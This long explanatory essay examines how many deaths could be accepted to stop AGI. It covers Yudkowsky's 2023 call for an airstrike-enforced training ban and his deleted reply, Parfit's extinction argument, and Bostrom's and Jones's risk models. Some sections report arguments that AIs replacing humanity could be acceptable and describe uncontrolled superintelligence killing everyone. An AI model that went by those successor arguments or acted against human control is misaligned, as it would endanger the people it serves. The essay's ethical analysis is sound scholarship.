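# How many deaths could be accepted to prevent artificial general intelligence

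## The question, the answer it received, and what it asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Many people who fear AGI are really afraid that it might lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at such work and that its makers might be unable to control. Some of them want to halt the development of more advanced AI, by agreement or by force, before superintelligence exists. But a halt could itself cause deaths. States might have to enforce it with weapons, other states might respond in kind, and medicines that advanced AI could have helped to find might come late or never. How many such deaths would be acceptable is a question for both ethics and policy. It drew wide attention in the spring of 2023, after a short Twitter exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

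Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. He had by then spent about twenty years trying to persuade the AI industry that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity unless its developers first learned how to make it care about people.

### The article and the notes on it

On 29 March 2023 TIME published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He was responding to an open letter of the same day, whose signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he did not sign. He thought that building a superhumanly intelligent AI in anything like current circumstances would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and that the research needed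 to avoid this could take thirty years or more.

So he asked for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs (the computations in which a model learns from data), with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips these runs depend on, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods grew more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, member states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In their diplomacy, they should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and the nuclear powers among them should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

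The passages on airstrikes and nuclear war spread most widely. Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. This was a reasonable summary of how Yudkowsky ranked the two disasters, but a poor one of what he wanted governments to do. Other readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign.

He answered on Twitter on 30 and 31 March, in notes that a reposted copy of the TIME article includes. He wrote that he had meant conventional strikes, and that the taboo against the first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him. He wanted allied states to accept the risk that a country whose datacenter they had bombed would retaliate with nuclear weapons, and to destroy the datacenter even if that country threatened beforehand to do so. He wanted them to announce this well in advance, because he blamed both world wars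 on a lack of clarity about what would make other states fight. He did not expect any of this to happen. He granted his critics that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that an alliance prepared to bomb outsiders would be "extraordinary", though he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

People were still arguing over the airstrike sentence in 2026, when Liron Shapira defended it in a debate with John Alioto. Shapira argued that any strictly enforced treaty has force behind it as a last resort, so calling for one is no more a call for violence than any other proposal for governance. This argument works well for a state that signs the treaty and then cheats, but less well for the state in Yudkowsky's sentence, which never signed.

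### The reply

Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* dates the question to on or about 1 April, three days after the article. Someone on Twitter remarked that Yudkowsky had "gestured at nuclear risk" and asked, "How many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI?" Yudkowsky replied that there must be enough survivors, close enough together, to form "a viable reproductive population", with some margin, and that they would need a sustainable food supply. If so, he added, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

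Yudkowsky later deleted the reply, so it survives only in other people's quotations. The best published one is in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, an article hostile to him that prints the whole reply. A commenter in an online discussion of the affair, who was critical of Yudkowsky but saw no evidence that he favoured a nuclear first strike, quoted the same words and more of the question. The wording therefore seems secure. His reason for deleting the reply is less certain, since it rests on the commenter's account that he worried some people would take it as advocacy of a nuclear first strike. That worry fits the notes he wrote on 31 March, but if Truthdig's date is right, he wrote them before anyone had asked the question. The notes explain his own article and don't withdraw or soften the reply.

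Yudkowsky named no number, but his condition is very loose, because a viable population can be a tiny fraction of the roughly eight billion people alive in 2023. Truthdig cites a study estimating that about three billion people would survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The condition would then allow about five billion deaths, provided the survivors could feed themselves. Truthdig's other article takes the condition to its extreme, saying Yudkowsky argues that more than eight billion people could acceptably die for the sake of reaching the stars. The arithmetic is defensible, but the motive is incomplete, because in the TIME article he dwelt on the people already alive, including children, whom he expected AI to kill. The mention of the stars does also suggest the view that extinction would be worse than any loss from which humanity could recover.

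### Outcome, act and policy

The question of how many people are "allowed" to die seems to be about permission. Yudkowsky answered by describing the kind of world that would have to remain afterwards, and both he and the questioner had in mind an article that proposed a policy for governments. The exchange raised at least three questions: which outcome is worse, which acts are permissible, and which policy is wise. Readers disagreed about which one he had answered. Some thought he had only judged one catastrophe worse than another, while others thought he had declared himself ready to accept actual nuclear devastation, not merely some risk of it, to prevent AGI.

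An airstrike that might provoke a war shows how far the answers can come apart. Suppose that a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement is about to finish a large datacenter, and that the allied states can destroy it with conventional bombs. The strike would kill two hundred people at the site. There is also one chance in twenty that the country retaliates and a billion people die in the war that follows. (These figures are only illustrative.)

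Two people may rank the outcomes differently because they disagree about AI, even if they agree about morality. Someone who is certain that the datacenter would produce an AI that kills everyone will regard even the war as the lesser disaster, since a billion deaths are fewer than eight billion. Someone who thinks the datacenter is harmless will regard even a strike that leads to no war as worse than leaving the datacenter alone.

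Even if both were certain that the datacenter is lethal, they could still disagree about whether the allies may bomb it. Some of the two hundred are cleaners and electricians who threaten nobody, and many of the billion live in countries that had no say in the decision. Someone can consistently hold that the war would be less bad than extinction and also that no one may kill those two hundred people, or gamble with the lives of that billion, to prevent extinction. The AI researcher Richard Ngo also uses war as an example in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023), an essay from the days after the TIME article. He lists reasons why someone might judge a war better than the alternative and still not endorse starting it. They might accept a moral rule against starting wars, or fear that endorsing one war would make others more likely, including wars they would never endorse.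 They might have been given the power to start a war only because people trusted them not to use it. Ngo's remaining reasons are that many others might dispute the facts or have different values. Going ahead alone would then be a kind of defection, which leaves everyone worse off when everyone does it.

Whether the allied states should adopt a standing policy of such strikes depends on more practical questions, including how reliably they can find a hidden cluster, how often they would bomb the wrong building, and whether the threat would stop construction before any bomb fell or drive the work underground. A government might reasonably conclude that one particular strike was permissible but that a general policy of striking was foolish. It might also favour threatening strikes while dreading having to carry them out, because a threat that works need never end in a strike. Yudkowsky allowed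 little room for that last position, writing in his note of 30 March that threatening force and then not having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it. Yet he too treated policy as partly independent of the facts about AI. He argued the next day that if the allies were going to bomb a cluster in any case, they should make this clear beforehand, even if they were wrong to think the cluster endangered humanity.

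Ngo also offered an explanation for the uproar. Philosophers who compare outcomes assume that saying "X is worse than Y" does not recommend bringing about Y. In policy arguments, listeners often hear it as a recommendation, and Ngo thought they were partly right to do so. By that standard, Yudkowsky did much to invite the reading he later regretted, because someone had asked him what was allowed and the only limit he gave was the number and condition of the survivors.

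### Whose deaths

The reply also treats all deaths alike, whatever their cause. A halt could cost lives in three quite different ways.

People enforcing the halt would kill some of the victims themselves. The obvious cases are workers in a bombed datacenter, but Yudkowsky also wrote on 30 March that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a shooting war. Others would die if a government retaliated against a strike. The death toll from retaliation could range from zero to billions, and the states enforcing the ban would not make the final decision about whether or how to retaliate.

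Other people would die without anyone killing them, because a halt delayed or prevented useful AI. During a thirty-year halt, a patient might die of a disease for which a more capable system would have found a treatment in the tenth year. Yudkowsky came close to this point in the TIME article when he wrote that, with infinite freedom to write laws, he might exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. He added that he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the ban even slightly.

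A single figure for acceptable deaths hides moral differences between the deaths and differences in how well they can be estimated. A moral rule against killing the innocent applies clearly to the cleaner in the datacenter, less clearly to someone who dies in another government's counterattack, and hardly at all to the patient, whom the halt deprives of a possible rescue. Planners could estimate the deaths from a single airstrike fairly well, but the chance of nuclear retaliation is a matter of judgement, and the number of patients who could have been saved depends on the abilities of a system that nobody has built.

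### The two assumptions behind the reply

Yudkowsky's answer rests on two beliefs. The inevitability assumption is that companies or states will build AGI unless someone intervenes. The extinction assumption is that AGI, if anyone builds it under anything like present conditions, will kill everyone. He held something close to both. In the TIME article he described researchers who foresee a catastrophe and carry on because others would continue without them, and on 31 March he wrote, "I expect that we all die." It is harder to tell how certain he was, because he sometimes called extinction the most likely result and sometimes said that it will happen. He had also written about AI smarter than any human, while the question was about AGI, so his prediction applies to the question only if AGI would lead to superintelligence before anyone could prevent it.

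The reply depends on both assumptions, that AGI will arrive unless it is halted and that it will kill everyone. A successful halt that killed seven billion of eight billion people and left a billion survivors with enough to eat would comfortably meet Yudkowsky's condition. If both assumptions are true, the halt would save a billion lives, because all eight billion people would otherwise have died. If AGI would never have arrived, because its builders would have failed or given up, seven billion people would have died to prevent nothing. If AGI would have arrived but not killed everyone, the deaths would not have prevented extinction, and the survivors would also have lost whatever good AGI would have done them. Doubt about either assumption also weakens the case. If AGI has an even chance of arriving without a halt, and an even chance of killing everyone if it arrives, the probability of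 extinction is one in four. That amounts to two billion expected deaths, five billion fewer than the halt would cause. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is far worse than the sum of the individual deaths might accept the halt even at those odds, but it would still avert no extinction if either assumption were false.

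## The view that human survival outweighs any smaller loss

Yudkowsky's reply makes most sense to someone who believes that extinction would be far worse than any disaster humanity could recover from. Philosophers defended that belief long before the debate about bombing datacenters. Its best-known defence is a short passage near the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### Parfit's comparison

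Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone will agree that peace is the best of these and the death of everyone the worst. He then asked which gap is larger, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between that war and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, and a simple count of deaths supports them. In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill only 80 million more.

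Parfit thought those last 80 million deaths made a much larger difference, because they would also end human history. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could rebuild, and their descendants could enjoy most of that time, with whatever happiness, science and art it might contain.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) credits the astronomer Carl Sagan with what was probably the first estimate of how many people could live in the future. In 1983, Sagan assumed that humanity would last another ten million years with a constant population and an average lifetime of a hundred years. That gives 500 trillion future people, more than sixty thousand for every person alive today. Estimates that include settling other planets, or minds that run on computers,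 are far larger.

These people count only on the impersonal view, which holds that good lives make an outcome better even if the people living them would otherwise never have existed. Anyone who accepts this view and expects the future to be long and mostly good will find it hard to reject Parfit's ranking.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what the ranking implies for technology. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he began with a consideration that seems to favour haste, since each year of delay in settling space costs an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a sliver of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that measure the thirty years or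 more that Yudkowsky thought safety research might need would cost next to nothing. (The result changes if only people alive today count, and Bostrom himself took up their standpoint in a 2026 paper.)

In *Existential Risks* (2002), published a year before *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom went as far as defending force. He imagined that a laboratory had built a machine able to assemble almost anything atom by atom, and that others would soon be able to use such machines to make self-replicating devices that destroy the biosphere. Most countries would agree to controls. He argued that those that refused should first face pressure to join, and that if persuasion failed, the others should be ready to strike preemptively as a last resort. He wanted the strike to be no larger than necessary, and he suggested compensating the people of the country attacked, since many of them would bear little responsibility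 for their leaders' actions. This is close to the proposal that caused an uproar in 2023, which concerned large GPU clusters instead of assemblers.

### Why the limit is enough survivors

Suppose that Sagan's 500 trillion future people are at stake, and that a halt leads to a war that kills 99% of humanity. If the survivors are certain to recover, the war kills 7.92 billion people, while extinction would lose over sixty thousand times as many lives. But if the war lowers the chance of recovery by even one percentage point, the expected loss grows by five trillion future lives, more than six hundred times the number of people the war kills. Someone who reasons this way will worry much less about how many people die than about whether the survivors can recover. Yudkowsky's conditions about the survivors' numbers and food concern their ability to recover.

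This reasoning also explains why he could answer a question about numbers without giving one. On this view, a halt reduces one risk to the long future but adds another. If it lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and the chance of recovery by five, it is justified at almost any death toll.

But the argument supports a stricter limit than the one Yudkowsky gave. Torres cites estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist, which range from 150 to 40,000 people. Even the higher figure is only one in 200,000 of the people alive today, and a group that size might survive for a very long time without ever rebuilding an industrial society. Earlier generations would already have burned the coal and oil nearest the surface. Optimists reply that people took only about eleven thousand years to get from the first stone monuments to the present, and that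 the biosphere may last long enough for many more attempts. Nobody knows who is right. But if the survivors merely persisted, most of the future that was supposed to justify the deaths would still be lost, and a war that kills billions would very probably reduce the chance of recovery. A defender of Parfit's ranking therefore has a strong reason to fear the war as well as the AI.

### How the public ranks the outcomes

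Parfit's guess about most people seems to have been correct. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested five versions of his comparison on 1,251 British participants. The basic version described no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible, and left out the nuclear war. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst (83% in the basic version) then said which gap was greater. In the basic version, only 23% of them chose the gap between the 80% catastrophe and extinction.

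The other four versions tested possible explanations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In the third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the last, they told participants that humanity would reach a future without war, crime or depression, even after the 80% catastrophe, once its numbers had recovered. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the first and last versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share who thought extinction made the bigger difference, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

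| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Promised utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long term. Their results mostly fit this, although the effect of sterilisation in the American sample was too small to rule out chance. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit, and the researchers suggested that careful thought might persuade more people. But half of the British participants and six in ten of the Americans still disagreed with him after the reminder. Some of them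 may have understood the point but cared more about people who are alive. The utopian version won a clear majority by stipulating both the recovery and a splendid future, neither of which anyone could promise after a real war.

Other surveys suggest that the public would not give up everything else for survival. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that between 66% and 70% of American and Chinese participants called extinction within a century bad, while most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. When 185 Americans were asked whether reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, 63% agreed. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In the first American group,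 the median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to reach 30% to deserve first place. A follower of Bostrom would give it first place at a tiny fraction of that probability. Training some participants for ten to fifteen minutes to multiply the size of a harm by its probability did not change their priorities.

Most citizens don't seem to think about extinction in terms of people who have not been born. This matters to any government that hopes to justify enormous sacrifices by appeal to those people, though public opinion can't settle whether Parfit was right.

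### People who will never exist

If humanity died out, nobody would be left to miss the future. The 500 trillion people who might have lived would never suffer or be disappointed, and it is hard to say who would be wronged if they never existed. People who find this decisive usually hold a person-affecting view, meaning they judge an outcome by how it affects people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose.

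Torres, whose Truthdig article preserves Yudkowsky's full reply, clarifies the disagreement by separating Going Extinct from Being Extinct. Going Extinct is the process, including any pain and early death it involves, and Being Extinct is the state of affairs afterwards. People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think that only the process can be bad, so extinction by violence is simply the catastrophe with the highest possible death toll. People who hold a further-loss view think that the empty world afterwards is also bad, and may think it much worse than the process. Torres leans towards equivalence, with some qualifications, but insists that the violent death of eight billion people would be horrendous enough to give us strong reasons to prevent it.

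The difference matters a great deal for Yudkowsky's answer. On an equivalence view, a halt that kills 99% of humanity is barely better than extinction. It saves 80 million people and kills 7.92 billion, so it would be worth considering only if the chance of extinction without it were above 99%. Torres does give one reason why extinction might be somewhat worse than the number of deaths alone would make it. People in ordinary disasters console each other that it isn't the end of the world, and people who knew that it was would feel a despair that survivors of other catastrophes don't. This reason wouldn't apply if an AI killed everyone without warning, another case Torres considers, because nobody would know that humanity was ending.

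Person-affecting views also have uncomfortable consequences. Suppose everyone freely decided to have no children and the last generation died peacefully in old age. The philosopher Jan Narveson accepted that nothing would be wrong with this, whereas the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to reproduce "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Many people would find both verdicts strange. Parfit raised a harder problem in the same book. Any large policy affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If we use up the Earth's resources and leave the people of 2300 with lives barely worth living, none of them could say we had made them worse off, because they would never have existed under a different policy. An ethics that considers only harm to particular people has trouble explaining why this is wrong, while the impersonal view explains it easily.

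Extinction could also be uniquely bad for reasons that don't involve adding up unborn people's happiness, and Torres lists several. Extinction would leave projects such as a complete science unfinished, and if we are alone in the universe, it would remove the only beings capable of moral choice. Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is partly to want it to last, so anyone who values friendship, singing or jokes already has a reason to want humanity to continue. These ideas are attractive and don't depend on the complaints of people who never exist, but they are much weaker support for Yudkowsky's answer. The number 500 trillion can outweigh billions of deaths because it is so large, but Scheffler doesn't show that the survival of friendship and singing is worth seven billion lives. Someone could agree with him and still think Parfit's first gap is the larger one.

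The impersonal view can count against survival, because future people's suffering is included in the total along with their happiness. Some philosophers think the total would be negative. Schubert and colleagues found that the better their American participants expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen discussed arguments that extinction might be desirable and took them seriously, but concluded that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

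### Whether AI could carry the value on

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a future, but an AI that did so would still exist and might build a civilisation much larger than ours. If good lives count no matter who lives them, it is not obvious why they need to be human. The deaths of eight billion people would still be a moral disaster, but the loss of trillions of future human lives would be a weaker argument against AI if AIs lived good lives in their place.

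*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents one version of this argument. It argues that whether AIs share human preferences matters little to a total utilitarian, as long as the AIs' interests count morally and they get what they want. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, a writer with similar views suspects that people who make preserving humanity the chief goal of AI policy are biased against artificial beings.

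The dispute is partly about what "human" means. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. An AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction under these definitions, so two people who both want to prevent human extinction may disagree about whether it has occurred.

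The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks considers this way of thinking dangerous in itself. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that a utilitarian who is impartial between species would have to favour AIs over people if AIs could turn electricity into happiness more efficiently. He cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that describes a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of all resources and humans the rest. He fears that some utilitarians at AI companies will accept the risk of extinction when human survival conflicts with the chance of a vast and blissful AI future, though he doesn't claim that they want everyone dead. He also quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, but he gives no survey to support it.

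This is a forceful argument about who should control AI, but a weaker one against impartiality, because Hendrycks relies heavily on how appalling most people would find the impartial conclusion. A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion of the essay, objected that slave owners would have disliked the conclusions of impartial ethics too.

Another commenter offered a better reply to the successor argument. Even someone who would welcome a universe full of happy AIs has to make sure that the AIs we build are happy, and a superintelligence whose makers had failed to control its goals would pursue "whatever arbitrary inscrutable goals it has". It might cover the galaxy in machinery that feels nothing. This is much closer to what Yudkowsky fears than a civilisation of contented machines, and if he is right, extinction by AI would destroy the future as thoroughly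 as extinction by asteroid. The reply depends on facts about minds that nobody has built. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that an AI might be out of its makers' control and still have its own wellbeing as its goal. And if satisfied preferences are valuable in themselves, even an AI with a goal that seems pointless to us might produce some value by achieving it. Still, the successor argument works only if the AIs can have good lives and will have them, and we have little reason to expect either from an AI that nobody managed to design properly.

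Others reject AI successors whatever their lives would be like. *Why I am not a successionist* compares this to refusing to have one's family killed and replaced by smarter, kinder and happier people. Hendrycks recommends a more formal version called Eigenism, in which we care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. Most people will sympathise, but this view weakens the survival argument. If closeness determines how much people count, our distant descendants should count for very little, and the people a halt would kill, who include our own friends and relatives, should count for a great deal. We can't count 500 trillion strangers impartially and then abandon impartiality when some of them turn out to be machines. Someone who wants to keep both the huge number and the preference for humans has to show that AI successors would probably have worse lives than people,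 or no inner lives at all.

### From a worse outcome to a permitted killing

Even if Parfit was right and no AI would carry on anything of value, the ranking leaves open whether anyone may kill to avoid the worse outcome, as with the airstrike on the datacenter. Nobody in Parfit's example has to start the war, and Schubert's participants also compared catastrophes that simply happened. A utilitarian can answer that question from the ranking, because utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever has the best result. Anyone who accepts side constraints, moral rules that forbid certain acts even when they would produce a better outcome, needs some other reason to think that the rule may be broken.

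Bostrom seems to have noticed the gap in 2002, because he added two claims about permission to his argument from the size of the future. He claimed that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual prohibition on violating another country's sovereignty, and that a country which goes ahead with the dangerous technology without proper controls has in effect committed an act of aggression. Someone could accept his ranking of the outcomes and still reject either claim. The claim about aggression also does not justify killing people in neutral countries.

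Some of the philosophers who disagree most with Parfit also distinguish between which outcome is better and what people may do to bring it about. David Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity no longer existed, but he forbids killing anyone to achieve this. He thinks the only acceptable way is for people to stop having children.

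## The view that halting AI also costs lives

A thirty-year delay loses almost nothing by the reckoning of *Astronomical Waste*, because the galaxies will still be there when it ends. But many people alive today will have died by then. If advanced AI would have cured some of them, a halt would lead to deaths even if no one used violence to enforce it.

Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case for counting these victims in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He starts from the roughly 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. At that rate, about 62 million people die each year, and nearly 1.9 billion would die during a thirty-year halt. The halt would be responsible only for the deaths that a safe and capable AI would have prevented in time, which could be very few of them or most.

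### Surgery or Russian roulette

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, which a person can safely decline to do. Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease, who can expect to live for some months without surgery, with a small risk of dying on any given day. Surgery might kill him, but it could give him many more years in better health. Whether and when he should have it depends on the odds, how much he stands to gain, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

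In this paper, Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view and considers only the interests of people alive now. He therefore does not count the loss of humanity's long future, which settled the matter for him in 2003, and he leaves the impersonal view for later work.

His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People who faced that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching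 gives them 40. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%.

If success added only 20 years, 60 would replace 1,400, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Better lives would raise both limits. If a year after the launch were worth two of today's, the limits would be 98.6% for 1,400 years and 66.7% for 60.

Bostrom does not conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. When a reader took him to mean this, he answered that the model shows only when life expectancy would rise, and leaves out much else that matters. He also seems to have been unsure how strongly to state the general claim. The PDF of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website says it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the copy on the forum LessWrong says this "becomes plausible".

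### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, when it might be safer. In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5% of the people alive today die each year before the launch (one in 40, to match the 40 years they have left), while safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk that the launch kills everyone. If that proportion is a tenth and the risk starts at 50%, another year of research makes the launch about five percentage points safer. During that year 2.5% of people die, but an immediate launch would on average have killed half of them anyway. Waiting therefore lowers expected survival by only about 1.25 points, so it is clearly better at first. Each further year of research removes less risk, and the gain from waiting equals the loss after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%.

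The table shows some of Bostrom's results, with the starting risk across the top.

| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | never launch |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
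| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Fast progress in safety research shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress often shortens it too because waiting achieves so little. The longest waits come from a very high starting risk and slow progress, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expects. Someone who starts at 99% and expects research to remove 1% of the remaining risk each year should wait 35.5 years, even if only people alive today count. But under the same model, they should then launch at a risk of about 69%, which Yudkowsky would never accept.

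Bostrom also tries discounting, in which a year of life counts for less the further off it is. This makes centuries of extra life much less valuable. At a discount rate of 3% a year, with a starting risk of 50% and 1% progress, the best choice changes from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again an immediate launch. If extra years also matter less to people who already have many, the best choice is a wait of 4.4 years.

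In the later models, the speed of safety research can change. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, the risk starts at 50% and AGI is five years away. The best pause after it arrives is 1.3 years, and if people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best choice would be immediately. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is almost the opposite of halting before AGI exists.

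Giving priority to the worse off generally makes the best launch date even earlier. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them can't wait for the odds to improve.

The dates are ideals that nobody has the power to choose, and Bostrom warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good. A pause that came too early might leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Developers might move to secret programmes or to less cooperative states, and an exemption for national security would push the work towards the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI's abilities could jump suddenly and dangerously when it ended. A worldwide ban would need tight enforcement, which he fears could lead to totalitarian control or make the ban permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading developer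 using its lead to take extra precautions, though he notes that any such lead is now only months long. He also lists the risk of conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating, but his models include no deaths from it, so deaths in any war over a halt would add to those he counts.

He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but some readers took it as a recommendation. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent. He was 58 when he wrote this, old enough to gain a good deal if superintelligence were developed successfully soon.

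### Wealth and longer life

AI might offer wealth as well as longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for wealth as well. He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone when people first use it.

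The tolerable risk depends heavily on the utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Jones considers more sharply curved functions more realistic. In these, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. The coefficient of risk aversion measures this curvature and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in Jones's model.

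| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption, delivered at once, would justify a risk of only 7.1% in the second row and 2.6% in the third. Someone who is already comfortable gains little from being much richer, and has to be alive to enjoy it. The value of longer life is not limited in this way. Jones describes mortality and extinction as being "in the same units", since both are measured in years of life lost. If he is right about how quickly extra consumption loses value, the case against a halt rests mostly on lost medical progress, and lost economic growth adds little to it.

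Jones doesn't offer these figures as a guide to policy. In a simpler model, AI poses a risk of extinction every year, and he calls the annual risks he tries "completely made up". With logarithmic utility and a risk of 1% a year, the model implies that society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction while consumption grows 55-fold. If the risk is 2% a year, society should shut the AI down immediately.

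### Murder, and deaths that were coming anyway

The investor Marc Andreessen made the case more bluntly in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He thought medicine was in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He concluded that any slowing of AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) fairly asked about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. If a regulator who delays a cure is a murderer, then so is a company whose system kills people, so we have to compare the two death tolls before deciding which of them to blame.

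The blogger Nicholas Decker goes further in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that extinction is nothing special, because everyone alive will die anyway and extinction only changes when they die. He sees AGI as the only plausible escape from death, so he would develop it even at a substantial risk of extinction. He also thinks that opponents who appeal to moral rules are inconsistent, since everyone imposes small risks of death on others by driving to work or passing on the flu.

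A nuclear war also only changes when people die, since they would all have died eventually. If that makes extinction less serious, it also makes a halt that kills seven billion people less serious. Decker could answer that the war's victims would lose their chance of immortality, but then he is measuring deaths by the years of life lost, and extinction would take all the remaining years from everyone. The comparison with driving is also weak. A driver puts a few people at a tiny risk that they impose on him in return, and most of us would take away the licence of a driver who had a one in ten chance of killing everyone in town.

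### How much depends on very long lives

The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the assumption of 1,400 further years of life. If superintelligence added five years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/45, or 11%. If it added one year, the limit would be 2.4%. If future years are discounted at 3% a year, 1,400 further years are worth less than twice as much as 40, and the limit falls to about 44%. Bostrom would reply that 1,400 years is a cautious figure, because a superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections, which cause many of the remaining deaths. But nobody on record has lived past 122, and a treatment that only ended cancer and heart disease would leave people to age and die of something else.

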